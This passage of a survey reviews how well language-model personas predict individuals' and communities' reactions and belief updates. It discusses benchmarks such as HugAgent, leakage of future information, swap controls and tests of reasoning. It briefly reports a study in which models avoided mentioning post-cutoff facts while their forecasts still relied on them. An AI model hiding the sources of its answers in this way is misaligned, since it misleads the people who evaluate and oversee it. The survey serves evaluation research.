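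macro2mind, a model with four billion parameters, is trained on daily prices from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, paired with news from the same time. It has to name the groups likely to be trading, predict how each will react to the news and to the others' reactions, and combine these predictions into a forecast of the next price. Its reward depends mainly on how close the forecast is and whether it gets the direction right. Training concentrates on price changes that the model forecasts much better when given a hint about which groups mattered. To simulate an individual, the model applies the same kind of reasoning to that person's profile.

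Zhao and colleagues tested it only on Humanual's political blogs. They used a different judge and scoring procedure, so their scores can't be compared with those of Wu and colleagues. All the methods below use the same four-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Trained on | Average state score | Reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing further | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Untrained, with the person's relevant past comments | Nothing further | 8.8 | 2.9 |
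| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Market prices | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| macro2mind | Market prices | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Humanual replies | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the reply score | Humanual replies | 12.4 | 5.3 |

Surprisingly, training on prices improved the reply score, and by slightly more than fine-tuning on real comments did. But the gain was one point out of 100, and retrieving the person's own past comments added half a point without any training. Reinforcement learning on real replies gained almost three times as much as training on prices. The comparison doesn't include the full HumanLM method.

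Training the model to forecast prices in the ordinary way made its simulated replies worse, as did using macro2mind's reasoning steps without its selection of price changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the reply score nearly tripled during training, from 1.2 to 3.4. Much of that rise was recovery, however, because the 1.2 was measured after a warm-up stage and was only half the untrained model's score.

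The training can't check whether the model's account of the traders is true. A price may rise because cautious investors changed their minds or because one confident trader placed a large bet, and either explanation could lead to the right forecast. Five human annotators rated macro2mind's reasoning as more plausible than that of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, with averages of 72 and 51 out of 100. They judged whether the reasoning explained the forecast, and had no record of the traders' real thinking to compare it with.

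## Predicting how a person will react to a new event

Most of the tests described so far hide a reply that somebody has already written. Predicting how residents will react to a decision their council makes tomorrow is harder, because no past post mentions that decision. How much harder depends on how the decision relates to what each resident has written before. Studies often group together four situations that require very different things of a persona.

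| Situation | Example for the woman | What her posts contain |
|---|---|---|
| A new question on a familiar issue | Should homeowners be free to add a storey? | Many arguments for more homes, which point towards yes |
| A new event on a familiar issue | The council approves flats on a disused car park | The same arguments, but nothing about this site or its design |
| An event that sets two commitments against each other | The council approves flats on the wood | Strong views on both, and no statement of which matters more |
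| An event that changes her mind | A survey finds that the wood was planted in the 1980s | Her old stance, and perhaps hints of what would shift it |

A program that copies her usual stance on housing will often be right about the new question. Her reaction to the car park is less certain, because she might dislike the developer or the rents. Personas meant to respond to current events, as Li and Conrad propose for SPIRIT, need to handle at least cases like this.

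The wood is different because her posts contain no stance on homes and old trees together for the model to copy. Suppose she supports a scheme when $w_h H > w_t T$, where $H$ is the number of homes gained, $T$ is the number of old trees lost, and $w_h$ and $w_t$ are how much she cares about each. Hundreds of posts praising new homes and old trees show only that both weights are above zero. The prediction depends on their ratio, and only a post in which she gave up homes for old trees, or the reverse, is evidence of that ratio. Her remark that no road is worth a 300-year-old oak is close to such a post, but it compares trees with roads rather than homes.

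In the fourth situation, the persona has to predict a *belief update*, which is a change in a person's stance, or in the weight they give their reasons, after new information. Nobody knows in advance who will change their mind, so a fair test has to include people who don't. Suppose 10% of residents change their minds after the survey of the wood, and a persona flags 80% of them but also 20% of everyone else. Only 31% of the people it flags will have changed their minds (8% of residents out of the 26% flagged). Its overall accuracy is 80%, lower than the 90% accuracy of a program that always predicts "no change".

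### Keeping the future out of the test

A test of prediction has to recreate what was known on the day. *TWICE* (2026), a system that generates a user's next post, expresses the task as

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid U, M_{\le t}, E_t)$$

where $U$ is a stable profile of the user, $M_{\le t}$ is their relevant history up to time $t$ and $E_t$ is the current event. The subscript on $M$ keeps later posts out of the history, but *TWICE* builds its description of a user's style from posts across their timeline, so later posts could still affect the profile.

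Other people's posts can also leak information about the future. Schwager and colleagues put each user entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so a model never trains on the person it will be tested on. But it can still train on comments that other people wrote later, or on their comments about the same article. The Luxembourgish comments run from 2012 to 2024, so a model could learn from the arguments of 2024 and then be tested on a comment from 2015. Splitting by date, as Wu and colleagues did for most of Humanual, prevents this.

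How a study splits its data into training and test sets can change its conclusion. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) examines models that forecast how widely a post will spread. Most earlier studies split their data at random, so the training set contained bursts of activity from the same period as the test set. In a small constructed example, splitting the data by time instead reversed the conclusion.

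Even a perfect split of the person's posts by date doesn't remove later information from the language model's training data, which may include the person's reaction to the event or reports of how other people reacted. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of forecasting questions, found that models can avoid mentioning later facts while their forecasts still benefit from them. Checking the model's reasoning for later facts is therefore not enough, and the study measured leakage from the accuracy of the forecasts. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) counts even a correct prediction as a failure if it relies on information from after the cutoff date.

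The safest approach is to test models on events from after their training ended. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about programming tests, notes that a developer may have had private access to material before it became public, and that later models can train on a test once researchers release it. Researchers therefore have to choose events that are recent for each model and keep collecting new ones.

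They can also test the model's recall directly. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes research ideas, asked five models about ten papers published after their cut-off date and found no reliable recall. It acknowledges that this test can't detect memory of a paper's methods or of its paraphrased content. For a persona, the equivalent would be to ask the model to complete the woman's real posts and describe how the town reacted.

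Running a swap control on events from before and after the end of training would help separate the two kinds of memory. If the model had memorised her posts, the score with her own history should fall on the later events, while the score with a stranger's history should stay about the same. If it had memorised the town's reaction, both scores should fall, but they would also fall if the later events were harder to predict.

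### HugAgent

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 with newer models) is the most detailed test of belief updates in individuals. The researchers recruited more than 120 people and kept 54, after removing those whose interviews were too short, repetitive or thin. The topics were universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras and "upzoning", which means allowing taller apartment buildings in low-density housing areas. Upzoning is very close to the woman's subject.

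Participants rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10 and how much each reason on a list influenced them from 1 to 5. They then read scenarios and gave new ratings. In one scenario, rents fall by 10–15% after the city allows more apartments. A chatbot also interviewed participants about their reasoning, starting with open questions and following up on the causes and effects they mentioned.

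The 1,742 test items belong to two tasks. In the 356 items on current beliefs, a model is given part of an interview and must identify how the person thinks one thing affects another, such as whether more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. In the other 1,386, it must predict the person's new ratings of a policy or a reason after a scenario. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale.

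| Predictor | Current beliefs | Beliefs after new information | Average error (five-point scale) | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people 14 days later | 84.8% | 85.7% | 0.68 | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% | 1.18 | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.4% | 67.1% | 1.17 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% | 1.29 | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with the most relevant answers repeated | 77.6% | 60.0% | 1.39 | 76.8% |
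| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 58.2% | 1.43 | 77.0% |
| Always the majority answer | 65.8% | 58.2% | 2.54 | 17.9% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% | 1.88 | 46.7% |

The best model score for current beliefs is about seven points below people's own consistency on a retest, and the best score for updated beliefs is 17 points below it. Only 18 people completed the retest, and the researchers kept the 13 whose demographic answers matched the first time. Even so, the gap on updated beliefs is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% interval for people starts at 80.9% and the highest for any model ends at 72.7%. The intervals for current beliefs overlap, so the models may be closer to people than the averages imply.

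The majority answer is the more awkward comparison. On updated beliefs it scores 58.2%, level with GPT-5-mini and within a point of several Qwen models that had read the person's entire interview. It does far worse on the other two measures, but both of those figures need care. If 58.2% of its answers are within one point on a five-point scale and all the others are wrong by the maximum of four, the average error is

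$$0.582 \times 1 + 0.418 \times 4 \approx 2.25$$

The reported error of 2.54 is higher than this maximum, so the researchers probably calculated it on a different scale or from different predictions.

The directional score gives a weight of 0.3 to detecting whether a rating changed and 0.7 to getting the direction right when both the person's rating and the model's prediction changed. A baseline that never predicts a change can earn only the first part, so it can't score above 30%. Its score of 17.9% probably means that about 60% of the ratings stayed the same, in which case the low score is mostly a result of the formula.

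The scoring also counts answers within a generous margin as correct. If only exact matches count, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls from 68.6% to 27.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro takes the lead with 35.7%. Every model predicts the new level of support better than the new weights of the reasons (75.1% versus 67.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

### Whose interview, and about what

The study by Li, Mo and colleagues has more controls than almost any other study of personas. In separate controls, they replaced the person's interview with demographic facts alone, a stranger's interview on the same topic, and the person's own interview on a different topic.

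| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o, current beliefs | GPT-4o, updated beliefs | Qwen2.5-32B, current beliefs | Qwen2.5-32B, updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% | 77.2% | 59.0% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% | 50.9% | 32.1% |
| A stranger's, same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% | 60.4% | 38.2% |
| The person's own, different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% | 55.8% | 33.1% |

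When predicting a person's updated beliefs, GPT-4o scored 23.3 points higher with that person's own interview than with demographics, and 23.8 points higher than with a stranger's interview on the same topic. This is unusually clear evidence that a model uses what it has read about the individual, because the stranger's interview did no better than demographics.

It is less clear how much the 23-point gain means. GPT-4o did worse than random guessing with demographics alone, so the gain starts from a very low base. With the full interview, it beat the majority answer by only five points. The full context also included the person's earlier survey answers. If most ratings hardly changed, a model could do well by repeating the earlier ones, without modeling how the person reasons. A baseline that repeats the earlier ratings would show how much of the gain could come from repetition alone.

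Very little of the benefit carried over between topics. When the models had the person's own interview on another subject, GPT-4o's gain fell from 23 points to about five, and Qwen's fell from 27 to one. A stranger's remarks on the right topic helped Qwen more than the person's own remarks on a different one. Li, Mo and colleagues conclude that models match the question to related remarks within a topic and don't work out how a particular person thinks.

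The results fit that conclusion, but no human readers attempted the same task, and some of these links may be too weak for anyone to use. One participant opposed taller buildings, expecting poorer residents to bring crime, and supported cameras to prevent it. A careful reader might have predicted the second view from the first. But the same person also wanted as little government involvement in housing as possible, and a reader who applied that principle to police cameras would have wrongly predicted opposition.

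The benefit of an interview on another topic varied widely among four participants examined more closely. For one, GPT-4o scored 83.9% on updated beliefs with such an interview, compared with 91.7% with an interview on the same topic and 39.0% with no interview. For another, it scored 30.0% both with the interview on another topic and with no interview.

### Detecting a change and predicting its direction

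GPT-4o was right about whether a person's view of healthcare would change only 49.4% of the time. When it correctly predicted a change, it also got the direction right 88.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B scored 33.2% for detecting change and 84.3% for direction, while people in the retest scored 80.0% and 96.7%.

Those detection scores are so low on healthcare that both models would have done better by ignoring the person and following the better of two simple rules, predicting that every view changes or predicting that none does. Exactly one rule is right about each view, so their scores add up to 100% and the better one scores at least 50%.

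The direction of a person's reaction is often easy to guess. Few people will like a policy less because it lowered their rent. But people vary in whether the news matters to them at all, depending on how firmly they hold the view and whether they had already taken the fact into account. Almost any reader would guess that learning the wood is only 40 years old would make the woman less hostile to the flats. It is much harder to tell, from posts in which she assumed the trees were ancient, whether this would change her position.

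### Why longer interviews did not help

Across the models tested this way, average accuracy on current beliefs was 71.1% with five questions and answers from the interview and about five points higher with all of them, though the margins of error were wide. Accuracy on updated beliefs started at 66.2% and stayed within a point of that as the models received more of the interview. In 43% of the combinations of participant and topic, the amount of context made no difference to the score on updated beliefs. The full interview was the single best length for only two of the 54 participants on each topic.

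In an experiment with 23 participants on the surveillance topic, the model's accuracy depended mainly on the first seven interview answers. Accuracy did not fall, and sometimes improved slightly, when the researchers kept those answers and replaced the rest with talk about the weather, but it fell sharply when they removed the first seven and kept the rest. On two of the three topics, a longer interview also made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

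Part of the reason may be how the interviews are structured. They open with broad questions about the policy, and the later questions are mostly about how strong particular effects are. In the transcript that Li, Mo and colleagues print in full, the participant complains more than once of having said the same thing throughout the conversation. Posts aren't ordered this way, and the woman's most revealing remark could be from any year and on any subject, so keeping only her first few posts would be a poor rule.

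Choosing the right passages seems to matter more than reading everything. Qwen2.5-32B scored 51.9% on updated beliefs when given five answers picked by keyword search, and 59.2% when given five picked by an embedding model, about the same as with the full interview. On current beliefs, however, it scored 73.0% with the five answers picked by the embedding model and 77.2% with the full interview.

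HugAgent's results don't transfer directly to personas built from posts. Its interviewer asked people which considerations affected their view and how strongly, and few people post that kind of detail. The new information was also hypothetical. Participants reported how they thought their opinion would change if rents fell, which may differ from how it would change if that happened.

### Newer models and real arguments

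In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) measured actual changes in people's views. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then simulated each person from their demographics, personality scores and familiarity with the topic.

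When the models also had the person's real starting stance, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting the final one. The average error ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting stance too, all six predicted final stances that differed systematically from people's. In a test on three of the models, removing the demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. This is fairly encouraging for personas built from posts, since posts on a familiar issue are more likely to contain a person's existing stance than their demographics or personality scores.

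The models' simulated opinions still changed more often and by smaller amounts than the opinions of real people, who usually kept their views but sometimes changed them a lot. The models' rankings of the comments by persuasiveness had almost no correlation with the rankings of the people they were simulating.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) also found that simulated people changed their views too readily. The study simulated 341 people who had rated a political statement, seen other people's ratings and then had the chance to revise their own. Eleven of the 12 open models shifted towards other people's ratings more consistently than the participants had, and the personas' changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they simulated.

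Li, Mo and colleagues describe the opposite fault, in which models keep a person's view fixed when it should have changed. The wording of the task probably explains some of the disagreement. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the ChangeMyView forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but the post's author had credited only one with changing their view. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the author, it reported a change that hadn't happened in 37.6% of all judgements and missed a real one in 8.0%. When it judged the same replies as an outside observer, it reported a false change in 8.6% and missed a real one in 38.2%. All eight models were less inclined to report a change as observers. How readily a simulated person changes their view may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the person being simulated.

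The models were not accurate in either role. Of the eight models, GPT-5.5 did best in the author's role, with a kappa of 0.178. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so this means it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models did badly even though they may have seen some of the outcomes in training, since the posts come from a public collection released in 2016. They also agreed with one another considerably more than with the authors. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

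The study gave each model only the post and the reply, so it measures the models' predictions of how a typical author would react. None of these experiments on changing minds gave a model a person's past posts, and all used models older than the leading ones of late 2026.

### How communities react to the news

Predicting a group's reaction should be easier than predicting one person's, because individual quirks average out. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *HANDLE WITH CARE*, tested this with 207 Reddit communities and 2,166 news articles about the Covid pandemic, all from 2020. For each post linking to an article, they took up to five of the most upvoted direct comments as the community's reaction, for a total of 9,947 comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote one comment per post under three conditions. In the first, the model was given only the article. The second added the community's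 name. The third also added the community's description of itself and required the model to reason about the community's values before writing.

GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment with a word such as "sarcastic" or "indignant", and the researchers derived a positive, negative or neutral attitude from each tone. Information about the community generally helped the models reproduce its overall character, including how positive it tended to be and how much its attitude varied, but did little to help them predict reactions to individual stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the attitude of the real reaction 63% of the time without knowing the community, 62% with its name and 60% with the description and reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 59%, 63% and 62%.

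The ceiling for this measure is low because members of a community disagree. Using the attitude of the most upvoted real comment gives a match of 68%, and picking a tone at random gives 40%. The models were further behind the most upvoted comment at ranking stories by how well a community would receive them. The rank correlation between simulated and real attitudes was at most 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the most upvoted comment. Both models were too negative about stories that the communities hadn't disliked.

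The problem is clearest with sarcasm. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when it had no information about the community. With the description and reasoning, the model's share also fell to 22%. But the share of its comments that matched the tone of at least one real comment under the same post fell from 36% to 31%. The model's overall rate of sarcasm had become accurate, but it was still sarcastic about the wrong things. A persona of the woman could likewise produce the right number of angry posts a year but direct the anger at the wrong decisions.

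The extra information also had uneven effects across communities, which an average would mostly hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone of 71 communities better in the third condition than in the first, and 103 worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 88 better and 88 worse.

These were also not real forecasts, because Google trained both models well after 2020. Their training data covered how the pandemic unfolded and may have included some of the threads. That should have made the task easier, so reactions to events after training could be even harder to predict.

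## Telling a person's own reasoning from a generic reaction

A simulated reply can match the real one even if the persona hasn't captured how the person thinks. Suppose a woman opposes a plan to build flats on a wood, and her persona does too. If nearly everyone on her forum opposes the flats, a persona built from any member's posts would probably have matched her. The persona may also have copied only her exasperated tone, which readers could mistake for her way of thinking. Or it may oppose the flats for a reason she doesn't share.

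A match is stronger evidence the less likely it was to happen anyway. Compare two hypotheses: that the persona follows the woman's own reasoning ($R$), and that it gives the usual answer of people like her ($G$). If matches on different events are independent, $n$ matches in a row multiply the odds of $R$ against $G$ by

$$\left(\frac{P(\text{match}\mid R)}{P(\text{match}\mid G)}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose a persona that has a person's reasoning would match her stance 95% of the time, and one that gives the usual answer of similar people would match it 80% of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds that the persona has her reasoning, rather than a generic reaction, by only 1.19, and ten matches in a row multiply them by 5.6. If similar people split evenly, so that a generic answer matches hers only half the time, each match multiplies the odds by 1.9, and ten in a row multiply them by more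 than 600.

Researchers should therefore choose events on which similar people disagree. If a scheme divides the town because renters support it and homeowners oppose it, a demographic persona could predict most people's stances. A better test for the woman is a site that divides people who, like her, both want more homes and defend the woodland.

### Same stance, different reasons

Even if the persona matches the woman's stance on many such events, it may do so for different reasons. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked a volunteer whether big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones appealed more. The volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. Two simulated replies also favoured big cities, but one gave the reason that small ones are too slow, and the other that big cities offer more opportunities. Scoring by stance alone would count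 both as correct. But if the choice were between a quiet town full of foreign students and a large city where everyone keeps to themselves, the volunteer's reason would favour the town, while the first reply's reason would still favour the city.

The simplest remedy is to compare the reasons as well as the stances, as some LLM judges do. But a persona can copy a reason from the history without being able to apply it. If the woman has often written that you can't replant trees that old, her persona might say the same about a row of saplings.

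### Changing one detail

A stricter test is to change one detail of the event and check whether the persona's stance changes when the person's does. Suppose three people oppose the flats. The woman thinks old trees are irreplaceable, a man wants the town to keep as much woodland as it has now, and a commuter expects traffic jams. The table shows how each should react to a change in the plan or in what people know about the site, if those are their only reasons.

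| Change | The woman | The man | The commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council plants twice as much woodland elsewhere | No change | Moves towards support | No change |
| A survey finds that the trees are only 40 years old | Moves towards support | No change | No change |
| The council bans residents of the flats from owning cars | No change | No change | Moves towards support |
| The flats go on the old bus depot, on the same road | Moves towards support | Moves towards support | No change |

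All three would have pressed "object" in the original consultation, but no two react the same way to all four changes. Replanting elsewhere is a particularly good test of the woman's persona. She would point out that new trees are no substitute for old ones, whereas a persona that welcomes any concession would soften, as the man does.

Seven of the 12 cells in the table are "no change", so a persona that never changes its answer would get those seven right. A study therefore needs to test each person with changes that should alter their answer and changes that shouldn't, and score the two kinds separately.

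A full test could go as follows:

1. Researchers find people who take the same stance on an event.
2. Before collecting any more answers, they read each person's history and write down one detail that should move this person but not the others, and one that should move the others but not this person.
3. They ask everyone about versions of the event that differ in one detail, mixed with unrelated questions so that the comparison is less obvious.
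4. They put each version to the persona in a separate prompt, so that it can't see which detail changed.
5. They repeat the fourth step with the history of someone else who took the same stance, as a swap control.

If a persona built from the woman's own history predicts her changes better than one built from an ally's history, it has captured something that distinguishes her from people who agree with her.

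The scenarios in HugAgent, the study of belief updates by Li and colleagues, come close to this. In one, participants consider how their views of surveillance cameras would change if the system kept footage for only two days and staff checked it only after a problem. That should reassure someone who fears constant monitoring, but not someone who thinks cameras don't prevent crime. In one printed example, the participant rated their support after the change at 8 out of 10, the importance of privacy at 4 out of 5, and the importance of freedom at only 1. However, Li and colleagues took the changes from outside surveys rather than writing them to separate particular people who shared a stance.

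A persona that passes the test on one issue may still fail on another. If the woman's posts state that old trees are irreplaceable, the persona only has to apply that rule to the wood. Suppose the council then wants to demolish a 400-year-old barn to build homes. Her posts about the wood don't show whether she cares about anything irreplaceable, in which case she would object, or only about trees, in which case she might not. HugAgent's models similarly lost most of their advantage when the person's interview was about a different topic.

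### Reacting to the wrong thing

A simulator can react about as often as people do but to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with AI assistants. Huang selected conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant either challenged or endorsed it. Several models received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. An LLM judge labelled whether each real or simulated message pushed back. A message counted as pushing back if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

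The models simulated users in general and had no history of the particular person beyond the conversation itself. But the method is a kind of changed-detail test, since what matters is how much the reaction depends on whether the assistant agreed:

$$\Delta = P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement})$$

Subtracting the real users' $\Delta$ from the simulator's removes any constant tendency to push back too much or too little.

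| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back equally often whether or not the assistant agreed with the user. Real users' pushback rates differed between the two cases, and Sol, Sonnet and Opus came much closer to matching that difference, although they pushed back far more often than people did. Haiku's rates look closest to those of real users, but Huang ran the Claude models on only about 200 conversations, too few to distinguish Haiku reliably from either Luna or the real users.

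Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. Huang had an LLM judge rate how correct the assistant's position was. In an endorsement, the user holds that same position.

| Assistant's position | Real users, after a challenge | Luna, after a challenge | Real users, after an endorsement | Luna, after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% | 7.2% | 16.2% |
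| Judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Luna therefore often argued against the person it was playing. In one conversation, a user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, objected that it was mistaken. If a model with the same habit played the woman, and a neighbour agreed with her that the wood was ancient, it might correct both the neighbour and the woman herself. Sol's reactions also depended on correctness, while Sonnet's and Opus's depended on both correctness and agreement.

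The size of Luna's failure is less certain than the first table suggests. After 21.2% of challenges, Luna wrote that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), which the judge counted separately from pushback. In about half of these messages that Huang had checked, the user was insisting in other words. Counting that share as pushback reduces Luna's shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them removes it. The pattern for correctness remains in both cases. The labels add further uncertainty because models supplied them, and a second judge agreed only moderately with the first about what was correct.

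Huang tried to fix this by putting real users' replies to similar challenges or endorsements in Luna's prompt. The replies brought Luna's overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements. The examples came from other users, so a person's own posts might work better. Still, the result suggests that posts in a prompt can make a persona sound right without making it react to the right things.

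Luna did better when told to use only what the user had shown they knew and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The difference between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, compared with 10 for real users in the same sample. Most of the improvement came because Luna stopped correcting its own user's claims. It still disputed challenges that the judge considered wrong about as often as before.

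### Asking people who know the person

Another way to test a persona is to ask people familiar with someone's thinking to pick out that person's real answer from among the model's. The best-known early attempt is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had participants choose Dennett's answer from the five.

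| Participants | Number | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 20% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 20% |
| Ordinary online participants | 98 | 24% | 20% |

The ordinary participants answered only five of the questions and got 1.2 right on average. If a participant recognises a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected fraction correct is $0.2 + 0.8k$. On that assumption, the experts recognised about 39% of Dennett's answers, the blog readers 35% and the ordinary participants 5%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to get at least 80% right, which would have required recognising 75%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

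The question that the experts found hardest, about whether humans could ever build a robot with beliefs and desires, gives good reason to doubt that GPT-3 had learned to think like Dennett, as these results are sometimes taken to show. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* prints two of the five answers, one of which is Dennett's. According to one, some existing robots already qualify, while according to the other, today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them. Whichever is his, the model produced an answer that sounds like Dennett but takes nearly the opposite position. The experts were judging whether he could plausibly have written each answer, and a philosopher who has written so much could plausibly have written several incompatible things.

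Participants in the Dennett quiz also couldn't ask follow-up questions. In *IMPersona*, 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. The models imitated 12 people. Some conversations were about general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others were about personal ones, such as a favourite holiday. After each conversation, participants judged whether their partner was the person or an AI, and rated how human their partner seemed from 1 to 7.

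| Conversation partner | Passed as the person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the person's messages | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| The same, with a memory of the person's life | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

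The prompted models had an excerpt from the person's chats and the same kind of memory, which a model had compiled from years of messages. Training a small model on the person's messages worked much better than prompting larger ones, and even 500 training examples were enough to match Claude. All these models are old by late-2026 standards. People mistook their real acquaintance for an AI in nearly 30% of conversations, so the best model's 44.4% should be compared with the real acquaintances' 70.5%, not 100%.

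The memory made little difference to how often the trained model passed. It raised the ratings on personal topics and lowered them on general ones, partly because the model sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. So the memory seems to have contributed biographical facts more than a way of thinking. Participants reliably caught the models by asking about current events or where the person was at that moment, but these questions test for live information rather than reasoning. The trained models also sometimes switched opinions partway through a conversation, which is a more relevant fault.

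How well the judges know the person can affect the result. Guo and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter model to build several simulations of a volunteer from about ten years of private messages. They showed seven friends and five strangers the volunteer's real answers mixed with simulated ones. The friends ranked the real answer first more often than they did any simulation, while the strangers often preferred simulated answers, even though they had read a basic profile of the volunteer. Guo and colleagues report that training helped most with everyday chat, where style matters, and retrieving old messages helped most with opinions and preferences. The study had only one volunteer, but it suggests that strangers' judgements are a poor test of whether a simulation captures an individual.

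*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compares a system's imitation of a person with imitations by that person's friends. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats with two partners at once and has to decide which is the real person, whom everyone involved knows. The team built a system to imitate one of the researchers, drawing on ten years of messages. Interrogators chose the researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, where the system took the researcher's place and a friend was the impostor, they chose the system 7 times. Neither result differs significantly from an even split, so the study can't establish that the system imitates the researcher better than friends do, or that it passes as the researcher.

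In rounds with only human players, participants told Wellyanto and colleagues that they had recognised people by writing style, signs of personality and facts about the person's life. They had little reason to look for anything else, because the conversations were about problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. If friends recognise the woman mainly by her bluntness, a blunt persona can pass as her even if it weighs homes against trees quite differently.

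To test reasoning, researchers could remove those clues by having a model rewrite every candidate answer, including the real one, in the same plain style, and by including only answers that take the woman's stance. Her friends would then have to recognise her by her reasons. If they still picked out her answer, the persona would have missed something about how she thinks. If they couldn't, the persona might have captured her reasons, or her friends might never have known them.

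### Whether there is any reasoning to match

All of this assumes that people have reasons that a persona could capture. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are mostly unaware of what drives their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) summarise this as the claim that people's explanations of their own behaviour are largely inferences or inventions after the fact. The woman might oppose the flats because she walks her dog in the wood, but sincerely believe she opposes them because of the age of the trees. A persona that repeated her argument would then match her justification but not the cause of her opposition.

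Experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, support this objection. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated abstract principles, and others rated statements about current issues such as state surveillance of e-mail. The experimenters then asked them to read out three of the statements and explain their ratings. By then, a hidden slip of paper had changed the wording of two statements, for example from "forbidden" to "permitted", so the same rating now expressed the opposite view.

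Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. According to three raters who read transcripts without knowing the original answers, 53% of participants argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants missed 31% of the reversals even when their original answer was at one end of the scale. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that voters during a Swedish election campaign detected no more than 22% of altered answers to political questions. If people can argue fluently for a view they have just rejected, a persona that reproduces someone's arguments may have captured only their skill at defending whatever view they think they hold.

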